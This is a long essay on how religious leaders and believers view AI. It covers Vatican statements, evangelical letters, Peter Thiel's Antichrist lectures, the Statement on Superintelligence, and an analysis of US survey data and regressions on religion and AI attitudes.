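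Schneider (2026), in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, argues that one of the encyclical's central threads is countering "the secular apocalypses that have spread in AI culture". The plural fits, since Kurzweil and Yudkowsky predict very different outcomes. If Schneider is right, Leo rejects the apocalyptic framing but still calls for regulation. These positions are consistent, because a technology can need regulation without threatening to end the world.

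### The Rome Call in Hiroshima

The best-known joint statement on AI by leaders of several religions, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, also began in the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and the Italian government signed it in 2020. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in January 2023. In July 2024, leaders from eleven religions, including Buddhism and Hinduism, met in Hiroshima, where many of them signed it too.

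The organisers chose a city that an atomic bomb had destroyed, which would have made visitors to the ceremony think about annihilation. Pope Francis sent a message repeating his call to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The six principles that the signatories committed to include no such ban and are closer to good professional practice.

Microsoft could sign the Rome Call because none of its six principles depends on a belief about God. This made wide agreement possible, but it also means that the document reveals little about how Muslims or Buddhists in particular might think about AI. A Muslim could cite the verse of the Qur'an in which the heavens, the earth and the mountains refuse a trust that humanity then accepts. The verse presents humanity as a steward but also describes it as unjust and foolish, so an AI executive would find it harder to use in a speech than Genesis 2:15. Buddhists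 do not believe in a creator who entrusted the world to anyone, so they would have to explain whom a steward answers to, perhaps the beings who would suffer from the steward's mistakes.

These signatures also carry less authority than an encyclical. Judaism, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism have no equivalent of the pope, so a rabbi or a monk who signs can commit his own organisation but not his religion.

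### American evangelicals and the race with China

In May 2025 two American ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter (Future of Life Institute, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025). They tell Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence" and that America has to win the AI race: "There is no alternative. We must win." They want tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also suggest an advisory council that includes people of faith to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

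Whether these demands are compatible depends on what the race is for. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to artificial general intelligence, and that his adviser David Sacks had warned that regulation would endanger America's position. A country can win a race for better medicines and still refuse to build machines it can't control. But a country that wins a race to general intelligence may get there before anyone has learned to control it. Moore and Rodriguez don't say which demand they would give up in that case.

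Hardly any of the letter's fear of AI comes from the Bible. To describe the danger, the ministers cite Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, whom they quote as suggesting that AI might end the world "but along the way, we'll see lots of great companies". They use Scripture to argue for a duty to act. Their phrase "for such a time as this" comes from the book of Esther, where a cousin tells the queen that she may have gained her position to save her people. They also claim that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. That claim is doubtful, because many traditions imagine paradise as rest and Genesis presents painful toil as a punishment, although Adam works in the garden before then.

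The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk from AI, distributed the letter to journalists, and Perrigo takes this as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups. Secular campaigners may have had some influence on ministers in this case, rather than only borrowing stories from religious traditions.

In June 2025 another group of American faith leaders, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to oppose a federal moratorium on state regulation of AI. Eight days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Many state governors and attorneys general had also opposed it, so nobody can credit the result to the faith leaders. But the coalition's request was easier to act on than a general appeal for wisdom, because a senator could vote for it.

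### Whether Christians should fear the end

The *Artificial Intelligence Preacher's Toolkit* from CARE, a British Christian charity that follows AI policy in Parliament, lists three stories that people regularly hear about AI: it will transform life as the printing press did, it will end the human race, or it is hype. CARE wants preachers to accept none of these uncritically and to tell "God's better story", in which technology is a gift from God and the human heart determines whether people use it for good or evil. It adds that doomsday predictions are "not something the Christian should live in fear of".

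Besides this advice on how Christians should feel, CARE predicts that "AI is not going to lead to the end of the world or humanity." It bases this on the belief that Christ reigns, has united himself permanently with humanity and will return. For a believer, that may settle the question of extinction, but it doesn't rule out smaller disasters. By the same theology, Christ was reigning during the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population. MacKay held the same belief about God and history, and he still warned of havoc.

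CARE contrasts the building of Noah's ark with that of Babel to show that technology can serve God. But Noah built the ark because he believed a warning that nearly everyone would die, so his example supports Christians who take such warnings seriously at least as well as it supports CARE's point.

A preacher who followed CARE's toolkit closely could calm a congregation about extinction, but CARE takes other dangers seriously. It tells preachers that the Chinese government uses AI to oppress the Uighurs, that gambling firms can use it to make their products more addictive, and that deepfakes make it harder to know what is true. It also passes on a rule from the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, that without coordination a technological race "will end in tragedy".

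Jonathan Barlow, who calls AI a divine gift in an essay for the Theopolis Institute, is more worried about a bad way of defending human dignity. He recalls John Henry, the railway worker in American folk songs who beat a steam drill and died of the effort. In May 2026 an intern named Aimé Gérard raced a humanoid robot at sorting packages. He sorted 12,924 in ten hours, 192 more than the robot, and finished with blisters. Barlow objects to treating output as the proof of human worth, as both contests did, because the machines will improve. He thinks Christians make a similar mistake when they try to prove that AI can't really reason. He believes human dignity rests on people being made in God's image and on God having become human, so no advance in AI can reduce it.

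Barlow also observes that in the Bible the wicked often acquire a technology first and God's people take it over later. The Israelites, for example, built a shrine with treasure they brought out of Egypt. He asks, "What if androids are a good gift of God?" He hopes they will help build the garden city described at the end of Revelation, so the Bible's last book gives him a reason to welcome more capable machines.

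In the same story, before the Israelites built the shrine, they melted down gold earrings to make a calf and worshipped it. Barlow warns against idolatry and wants Christians to separate themselves from what they make as a daily discipline. He wonders whether they should avoid personal pronouns for AI or keep it out of some parts of life. These habits might stop people from worshipping a machine, but they would do little about a machine that, unlike the Egyptian gold, acts on its own.

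### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Apocalyptic language about AI usually comes from people who want to slow AI down, but Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, uses such language against them. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ whose rise is supposed to begin the end times. The ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit whose initials stand for "Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society", hosted the lectures. Recordings leaked, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes the lectures as a warning about government overreach and a one-world state.

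Thiel gave the core of the argument in a New York Times interview quoted in Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025). He said the Antichrist would take over the world this way: "you talk about Armageddon nonstop. You talk about existential risk nonstop." Thiel doesn't dismiss the risks. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in 2024, he discusses Armageddon and one-world government as two dangers in tension. His reasoning seems to be that frightened people will accept any power strong enough to protect them, that this power would have to rule everywhere because a catastrophe could start anywhere, and that nobody could escape it if it turned bad.

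Thiel thinks earlier centuries might have pictured the Antichrist as a mad scientist. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Thiel's modern version as a kindly administrator who talks about safety and ethics. In Thiel's account, Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg are the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who help to build his institutions without knowing whom they serve.

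Thiel's version of the apocalypse gives people a way to delay the end, which the ancient apocalypses did not. He has long been interested in the *katechon*, a mysterious restrainer in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians who holds back the lawless one. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, Farrow traces this interest to the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who introduced Thiel to the work of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi party member who had revived the idea. People who oppose a world state can see themselves as helping the restrainer delay the end.

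The biblical and literary support for the theory is weak. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things, Thiel and Sam Wolfe interpret Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), a tale about an island with a secretive college of scientists. They argue that the island's real ruler, Joabin, is the Antichrist, partly because he is Jewish, which repeats a medieval legend with an ugly history. Bacon's scientists have aircraft and submarines, and they decide in private which inventions to publish. They resemble an AI company with a powerful unreleased model more than they resemble a regulator.

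Thiel and Wolfe also treat "Peace and safety!", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, as the words that herald the Antichrist. Paul attributes it to complacent people whom destruction is about to surprise, a description that doesn't fit someone who constantly talks about existential risk. Thiel could answer that his Antichrist frightens people first and comforts them afterwards, but that sequence isn't in the verse.

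In July 2026 Thiel and Wolfe published a second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", which relies on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. In Lichtenberg's retelling, the Antichrist brings peace and offers each Christian church what it has always wanted. An elder named John exposes him by asking what he personally believes about Christ, which he can't answer. Because this is a test of faith, a devout regulator would pass it.

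The essay also draws on Pope Benedict XVI, an odd ally because his encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009) called for a "true world political authority" to deal with matters including disarmament, the economy and the environment. He wanted this authority to obey the law and to leave to smaller bodies what they could do themselves. Catholics call the second condition subsidiarity, and the Vatican applies it to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, which gives families, companies and governments roles alongside international organisations. Thiel can reasonably doubt that a world authority would respect such limits, but he would be disagreeing with Benedict.

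Thiel has been harsher about the current pope. National Catholic Reporter recounts that at a festival in Aspen in June 2026, he said Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", arguing that the encyclical might slow American AI but would not slow China's. The audience laughed, but the remark contains a serious argument that doesn't depend on belief in an Antichrist. If one side in a race holds back, the other may win. The obvious remedy is an agreement that binds both sides, but Thiel's theology makes him suspicious of such agreements. To rule one out, he would have to show that they tend to grow into a world state. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states and sends inspectors into chemical plants, yet it has not become a government in nearly thirty years. An AI treaty might need much more intrusive inspections, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter, but it does put the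 burden of proof on Thiel.

Lichtenberg argues that Thiel's theory of the Antichrist shuts down debate. If the people who propose a safety test are unwitting soldiers of the Antichrist, there is little reason to ask whether the test is good. Lichtenberg also complains that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel. This objection is weaker, because the resemblance doesn't refute Thiel, just as a resemblance to religion doesn't refute Yudkowsky.

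Catholic scholars have mostly been hostile to Thiel's lectures. He repeated them in Rome, near the Vatican, in March 2026, and after objections the Catholic universities initially linked to them denied any official involvement. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, called the plan a kind of "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026). The church historian Massimo Faggioli told National Catholic Reporter that Thiel "truly believes that we are in the end times".

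### The Statement on Superintelligence

Benanti had already supported the kind of restriction Thiel warns about. He was an early signatory of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and more than 100,000 people have since signed. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it.

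Some other signatories with well-known religious commitments have almost nothing in common with Benanti politically. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, is a Catholic who has often attacked Pope Francis, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck is a Latter-day Saint. They could all sign because the statement contains no theology. Its short preamble lists the loss of jobs, freedom, dignity and control as well as extinction, and each signatory can care about a different item. Benanti may have signed to protect human dignity and Bannon because he distrusts technology companies, but their signatures don't show their reasons.

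The statement takes nearly the same position as Moore and Rodriguez's letter, accepting useful tools and rejecting superhuman systems that nobody can control. But it omits their demand to win the race, which makes its limit much firmer. A friar who has spent years promoting responsible AI wants to forbid one kind of it altogether, while an investor who lectures on the Antichrist wants fewer restrictions. Whether someone talks about duty or the end of the world is therefore not enough to predict which laws they want.

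Thiel could fairly ask who would enforce the prohibition. The statement leaves this open. Its supporters will eventually have to choose between a treaty, national laws that other countries may ignore, and something closer to the world authority Benedict had in mind.

### Leaders and members

None of these documents is good evidence of what ordinary believers think. Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God in the United States, signed the letter to Trump, but the church's members did not vote on it. A man further down the Future of Life Institute's list describes himself only as "Christian and father". Preachers may never open CARE's toolkit, and if they do use it, their congregations may not be listening.

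Even Catholics, who have an official teaching, often don't follow it. Most American Catholics reject their church's ban on contraception, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to follow an encyclical on AI more closely. Vice President JD Vance is a Catholic who once worked for Thiel and, according to National Catholic Reporter, credits him as a major figure in his conversion. Vance's religion alone doesn't show whether he agrees with the pope or with Thiel about regulating AI.

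The people who publish statements about AI are also unusually interested in it. Pastors with no opinion about AI don't write to the president about it, so open letters will make religious communities look more engaged with the subject than they are. Finding out what members believe requires asking them, as pollsters did after the encyclical.

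## Surveys of religious belief and attitudes to AI

### Polls before and after the encyclical

On 29 May 2026, four days after Pope Leo released his encyclical, YouGov (2026) began a poll of Americans for *The Economist*. It asked respondents about five lightly edited statements on AI without naming their sources. Eighty-three percent agreed with a statement from the encyclical that AI doesn't know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Sixty-one percent agreed with another, that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they keep their capacity for relationship and love. Twenty-two percent agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50 percent disagreed.

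The pope's statements and Yudkowsky's make very different claims, so these numbers don't show that the pope is more persuasive. Someone can agree that a chatbot doesn't understand friendship and still expect a later machine to kill her. Someone who thinks extinction is quite possible may still reject Yudkowsky's statement, which claims it is certain. Americans who like the pope and those who dislike him agreed with his statements at similar rates. YouGov concludes that his ideas about AI are less polarising than other aspects of his papacy, which is fair, though few people of any religion would say that a chatbot knows what love means.

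In the same poll, 65 percent said AI was advancing too quickly. On 9–11 May, before the encyclical came out, 71 percent had said so in answer to a slightly different question. The drop doesn't show that the encyclical calmed people down, because the two polls also had different respondents and there was other news about AI in the three weeks between them. YouGov's account also doesn't give separate figures for people who had heard of the encyclical and those who hadn't.

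There may have been no change to explain. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives a figure of 63 percent for February, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives 64 percent for September. The 71 percent from early May is the outlier.

### How worried Americans are, and whom they trust

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults for the September poll. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents did not have to give up anything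 else to say this, and about half also put a high priority on promoting innovation.

Many of the people who want the government to control AI don't trust politicians to do it. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent said neither could do a good job, 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. In a poll of registered voters reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A preacher may therefore persuade a congregation that AI needs rules without persuading it to support a particular law.

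Trust in AI systems themselves is also low. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025. Forty-nine percent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content, but only 22 percent thought it could make the right decisions without human supervision, and 20 percent that it could tell right from wrong.

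The best-known measure of concern about AI comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2025). Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, put this question to 5,023 adults in June 2025. Fifty percent were more concerned, 10 percent were more excited and 38 percent felt both equally.

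Concern on this measure rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has hardly moved since. Between those two surveys, ChatGPT became widely known, and prominent researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. The timing therefore can't show whether people were reacting to the warnings or to ChatGPT.

Most people who worry about AI give reasons other than apocalypse. Kennedy and colleagues found that 57 percent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and asked those people to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from 27 percent of them, was that AI would weaken human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Seventeen percent, or about 10 percent of all adults (0.17 × 57), mentioned people's ability to control AI. These answers include one from a man who worried that regulation would be too slow, a much milder concern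 than extinction. People are more likely to agree with a frightening idea when a pollster suggests it than to raise it themselves, as the 22 percent who agreed with Yudkowsky illustrate.

### Forbidden power and the duty to build

Eom and colleagues also asked moral questions similar to those in the old stories, without mentioning religion. Twenty-nine percent of respondents agreed and 46 percent disagreed that "Humanity should not have the power to create artificial intelligence," which is roughly the complaint against Prometheus. Twenty-seven percent thought it wrong to create AI whatever its benefits.

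Thirty-six percent agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible *not* to create AI, and 34 percent disagreed. The first view resembles the lesson Donald MacKay took from the parable of the talents. A speaker who calls for "responsible AI" will therefore reach listeners who understand the phrase in opposite ways.

A majority, 59 percent, expected that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Many of them must also have declined to call AI wrong in itself. They may think the technology is permissible but that somebody will misuse it, a view closer to CARE's advice to preachers than to the myth of Prometheus.

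Contrary to the Vatican's teaching, 65 percent of those surveyed agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Some may have meant the companies behind the systems. If they meant the software itself, their answer would relieve those companies of some responsibility.

Eom and colleagues break down their results by party, age, education and several other characteristics, but not by religion. Their data therefore can't show whether believers are more likely than others to think humanity should not have this power.

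### The pictures people have of AI

In 2019 Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published "Scary Robots", a nationally representative survey of British opinion. They described the four hopes and four fears from Cave and Dihal's study of AI stories and asked people how each made them feel. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. The other two hopes, gratification and dominance, worried more people than they excited, so an optimistic story may not reassure its audience.

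A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots. Many also felt unable to influence how AI developed, some because they thought companies or governments had all the power, others because they thought technology followed its own course. The survey is now dated, since hardly anyone in 2019 had talked to a capable chatbot.

For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI and collected more than 12,000 over twelve months. They sorted the metaphors into 20 common types and used language models to score how human, warm and competent each one made AI sound. Over the year, scores rose by about 34 percent for human-likeness and 41 percent for warmth.

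People whose metaphors made AI sound warm and competent tended to trust it more. The metaphors and scores accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in trust and 18 percent of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. That is a lot for a short phrase, though most of the variation remains unexplained. The direction of influence is also unclear. People who call AI a friend may trust it because they picture it that way, or they may have chosen the word because a chatbot had already helped them.

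If warm metaphors increase trust, garden and parent images, such as describing a model as a growing child, could make people rely on the model more, even when the speaker only meant to remind its developers of their duties. Cheng and colleagues' data make this plausible, but testing it would require assigning the metaphors at random.

### What surveys of Christians find

Large national surveys rarely break down their results on AI by religion. Pew has data on its panel members' religious affiliation, which it uses to weight the sample, but Kennedy and colleagues report concern about AI by sex, race, age, education, party and frequency of AI use, not by religion. Most available figures on religion and AI come from organisations that study or serve churches.

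Barna, a research company that specialises in American Christianity, worked with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, to survey 1,514 adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors the next month. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* reports that 66 percent of practising Christians said AI was improving their lives and 57 percent said it was a threat, so at least 23 percent said both. Barna generally counts people as practising Christians if they call their faith very important and have been to church in the past month.

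Practising Christians were more optimistic about AI than the general population and nearly as concerned. Barna found that 44 percent of practising Christians used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31 percent of all adults and 29 percent of non-practising Christians. The gap between practising and non-practising Christians is evidence against the idea that Christian belief by itself makes people avoid AI.

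Pastors were more worried than their congregations. Seventy-two percent called AI a threat, and only 16 percent said they used it often in their personal lives. They may be more worried because they know more theology or because they have less experience of AI. They may also fear for their own jobs. Barna found that 72 percent of practising Christians also worried about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders.

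People can trust AI with a task and still worry about how it will do it. Christianity Daily's *Half of practicing Christians trust AI for spiritual growth* reports that 48 percent of practising Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually, although Barna found that 83 percent worried about it misinterpreting scripture. Among all American adults, Kennedy and colleagues' Pew survey found that 73 percent wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. The surveys asked different questions of different populations and recruited people differently. Pew draws its panel from random samples of home addresses, while Barna filled quotas online, which may attract people who are comfortable with technology.

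Barna reports margins of error of 2.0 points for the adults and 2.8 for the pastors, but the usual 95 percent formula gives about 2.5 and 4.7 for random samples of those sizes. The margin for practising Christians alone must be wider than for all adults. The 15-point gap between pastors and practising Christians is probably too large to be due to chance, but a difference of three or four points between faith groups could easily be.

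Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans who attend Protestant services at least once a month. Sixty-one percent agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity," including 67 percent of those with evangelical beliefs and 55 percent of the rest. Respondents counted as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agreed with four statements, including that the Bible is their highest authority and that only those who trust in Jesus Christ alone receive eternal salvation.

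Since 61 is halfway between 55 and 67, about half the sample must have held evangelical beliefs. The 12-point difference is unlikely to be chance, because with about 600 people in each group the margin of error is roughly 5 or 6 points. But the statement is about AI's influence on Christianity, and people who care more about Christianity will naturally worry more about anything that might influence it. The statement doesn't measure fear of losing control of AI, and the survey included no non-religious people for comparison.

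In a Lifeway survey, 42 percent of churchgoers said they would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI, and 43 percent disagreed. Among those under 30, 50 percent would value one, compared with 33 percent of those aged 65 or over.

An earlier survey by the American Bible Society had different results from Barna's. It covered 2,506 adults in January 2024, and the society's chief program officer said that practising Christians were "even more concerned about AI than the general public", according to Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence* (2024). Movieguide's *Christians More Suspicious of Artificial Intelligence, New Survey Reveals* adds that they were also more likely to expect AI's bad results to outweigh the good. Practising Christians may have become more positive about AI as they used it, but the difference could also arise because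 the two organisations asked different questions of different samples.

Data on Catholics are harder to find. ACS Technologies' *What Catholics have told us about AI* describes a survey of 1,500 people by a company that sells software to churches. About 315 of them (21 percent) were Catholic. The company ran the survey in March 2026, two months before the encyclical, so it could have served as a baseline if anyone had asked the same Catholics the same questions that summer.

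Religion may matter more when a technology changes the human body. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that about 8 in 10 White evangelical Protestants thought one use of brain chips would be meddling with nature. Someone who holds that view can still be happy to use a chatbot, for example to plan a Bible study.

### Reading a religious difference in a regression

Comparing percentages doesn't account for other differences between religious and non-religious people. Researchers try to account for them with regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with an attitude when the others are held constant. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford, published a good example in 2019, based on a survey of 2,000 American adults. The survey predates today's chatbots, so it is more useful for learning to read regression results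 than for knowing what Americans think now.

The results are in *Appendix C* of the centre's report. The outcome measured is support for developing AI, rather than fear or trust, and a higher number means more support. The researchers standardised the answers to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, so a coefficient of 0.16 means a difference of 0.16 standard deviations.

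| | Coefficient | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No religious affiliation | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Born-again Christian | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.08 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary between random samples. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the coefficient to 1.96 above it. For people with no affiliation, 1.96 × 0.05 is about 0.10, which gives an interval of 0.06 to 0.26. The comparison group is presumably Christians who don't call themselves born-again, since the table has a separate line for members of other religions.

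People with no religion supported AI development somewhat more than these Christians did, after the researchers controlled for age, sex, race, education, employment, party, income and experience of computing. The difference was small. If answers in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with no religion would be more supportive than a randomly chosen Christian from this group about 55 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Programming experience had a coefficient of 0.30, nearly twice as large as the difference between the two groups. All the characteristics in the table together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in support.

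The interval for born-again Christians includes zero, so the survey is not good evidence that they were less supportive than other Christians, though it can't rule out a small difference in either direction. Subtracting the coefficients puts born-again Christians 0.20 below the unaffiliated. The standard errors alone are not enough to calculate an interval for that gap, because the two estimates share a comparison group and their errors are therefore related.

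The survey also asked about developing high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do nearly all economically important work better than a typical person. There is no sign that religion matters more here than for AI in general. The coefficient for no affiliation was smaller, at 0.09, with an interval of about −0.03 to 0.21, but that interval overlaps heavily with the one for AI in general, so religion may matter equally in both cases. One might expect religion to matter more for the more powerful machines if religious stories about the end of the world turned believers against AI.

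### End-times beliefs and global risks

Religious affiliation only roughly indicates what people believe about the end of the world. Psychologists Matthew Billet and colleagues developed a scale to measure those beliefs directly. They tested it in six pilot studies and surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime, according to the University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. The researchers chose participants to represent a range of religions, so this share may not match that of the country as a whole.

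The scale separately measures beliefs that people often treat as one, such as how near the end of the world is, who or what will cause it, and whether it is welcome. Participants then answered questions about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological.

| Belief about the end of the world | What people who held it tended to think |
|---|---|
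| It is near | Global risks are severe and justify extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Global risks are serious |
| Divine forces will cause it | Extreme preventive action deserves less support |
| It leads to a utopia, and one has a personal part in it | Threats that distress other people are tolerable |

PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* gives the results for nearness and for human and divine causes. The last row comes from Billet's comments to DW, where he suggested that such beliefs help people cope with an uncertain world. John of Patmos offered his readers a similar consolation.

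These distinctions help explain why people with apocalyptic views of AI want different things done about it. Someone who expects people to cause a terrible end soon should be receptive to Yudkowsky's call for a ban. A Christian who expects God to end history may agree that terrible things are coming but see little point in a treaty. The results describe averages, however, and some believers in a divine ending will reason like MacKay, who shared that belief and still thought people had a duty to act.

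The study's measure of support for "extreme action" also leaves out many ordinary policies. A person could oppose drastic measures and still want companies to test their models before release. The study therefore doesn't show that people who believe in a divine ending oppose AI regulation.

The study is also not mainly about AI. PsyPost notes that each participant read about only one of the five kinds of risk. If the researchers divided them evenly, about 280 people considered technological risks, or fewer than 50 from each of the six religious groups. Those groups are too small to show much about how, for example, Muslims with end-times beliefs see technological dangers.

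People's beliefs about the end of the world may also result from their worries rather than cause them. Someone who reads about wars, pandemics and AI every evening could easily decide that the end is near. The belief would then predict concern about global risks without having caused it.

Billet reports that end-of-world beliefs generally declined with age but stayed stable or increased among evangelical Protestants and Muslims. Researchers therefore can't assume that these beliefs change with age in the same way in every religion.

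Research on climate change has examined end-times belief for longer, but it does little to settle the question. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the climate evidence as mixed and mentions young evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal rather than outright destruction.

### Age, education and politics

Suppose that 60 percent of older people and 40 percent of younger people are worried about AI, whether or not they go to church. Suppose also that 70 percent of churchgoers are older, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. Then 54 percent of churchgoers will be worried (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40), compared with 48 percent of the others (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40). A pollster would find a six-point gap between the two groups, but it would be due entirely to age. This is called confounding, where a third characteristic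 is associated with both religion and the attitude and so makes them look connected.

Concern about AI differs considerably by age, education and sex. Kennedy and colleagues found that 56 percent of people aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47 percent of those under 30. The share was 54 percent among people with no more than a high school diploma and 43 percent among those with a postgraduate degree, and it was 10 percentage points higher among women than men. In Lifeway's survey, 67 percent of churchgoers with some college education worried about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 56 percent of those with a bachelor's degree, a gap nearly as large as the one between people with and without evangelical beliefs.

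Barna grouped people by whether they saw high or low opportunity and high or low risk in AI. Movieguide's *What Do Christians REALLY Think About AI?* reports that 19 percent of practising Christians saw both as high, as did 18 percent of Generation Z and 20 percent of millennials, but only 2 percent of baby boomers. Barna concluded that age and exposure to AI might matter as much as religious engagement.

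Party affiliation may hide or create religious differences in attitudes to AI, depending on the survey question. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, at 50 and 51 percent, but were 22 points apart when AP-NORC asked in September 2026 whether AI was developing too quickly. White evangelicals are mostly Republican, so on a question like AP-NORC's they could look relaxed about AI because of their party, even if their faith made them more worried.

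Controlling for all these characteristics can also be a mistake. If a religious upbringing influences how long people stay in school or how they vote, then religion affects their attitudes partly through education and politics, and a regression that holds those constant removes that part of the effect. The 0.16 in the 2019 survey is the difference associated with having no religion among people who are alike in party, schooling and the other controls. The total effect of having no religion may be larger or smaller.

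Frequency of use is especially hard to account for. Kennedy and colleagues found that 42 percent of people who used AI at least several times a day were more concerned than excited, compared with 62 percent of the least frequent users. Practising Christians use AI more than average, which might explain their optimism. But people who are already optimistic about AI are more likely to use it, so controlling for use may partly control for the attitude a researcher wants to explain.

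### Automation and religious decline

AI may also affect religion. In *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines* (2023), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues analysed four datasets covering more than 3 million people. They found larger religious declines where exposure to robots and AI was greater. The pattern appeared across countries, metropolitan areas and individuals, and the main results held after they accounted for economic conditions and other technologies. They argue that people have less practical need of God when machines can help with problems they once prayed about.

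If they are right, part of the religious gap in attitudes to AI could arise even if religion had no effect on those attitudes. For example, two colleagues might both attend church until one begins working with AI, comes to like it and gradually stops going. In the next survey she would appear as an unaffiliated supporter of AI, and her colleague as a less enthusiastic Christian. An analyst might conclude that leaving religion had made her more favourable to AI, when her work with AI had changed both her religion and her opinion of the technology.

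Jackson and colleagues' evidence is about religious decline, so it doesn't prove that this accounts for the difference in the 2019 survey. The gap in that survey remained after controls for programming experience and computing degrees, though those are imperfect measures of how much AI someone encounters at work. To settle the order of events, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and record when their use of AI, religious practice and opinions each changed.

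Barna found that practising Christians were heavy users of AI. This does not necessarily contradict Jackson and colleagues, because a survey of people who practise now leaves out anyone who has already stopped.

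## Comparisons between countries and religious cultures

Surveys of Americans reveal little about Buddhism or Shinto, the native religion of Japan, because few Americans practise either. The best-known claim about religion and intelligent machines is that the Japanese welcome robots because Shinto and Buddhism do not sharply separate persons from things, while people in the West fear them because Judaism and Christianity set humans apart from the rest of creation. Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age* cites a popular version in which robots are "enemies in Europe" and "friends in Japan", but doubts that research supports such strict divisions.

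### Geraci's and Kaplan's versions

Geraci traces Western hopes for AI to Jewish and Christian apocalypses, and argues that religion also affects how the Japanese receive robots. In Shinto, a spiritual power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks, rivers and things people make. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for the robots and workers brought flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession, and some people prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori later wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha.

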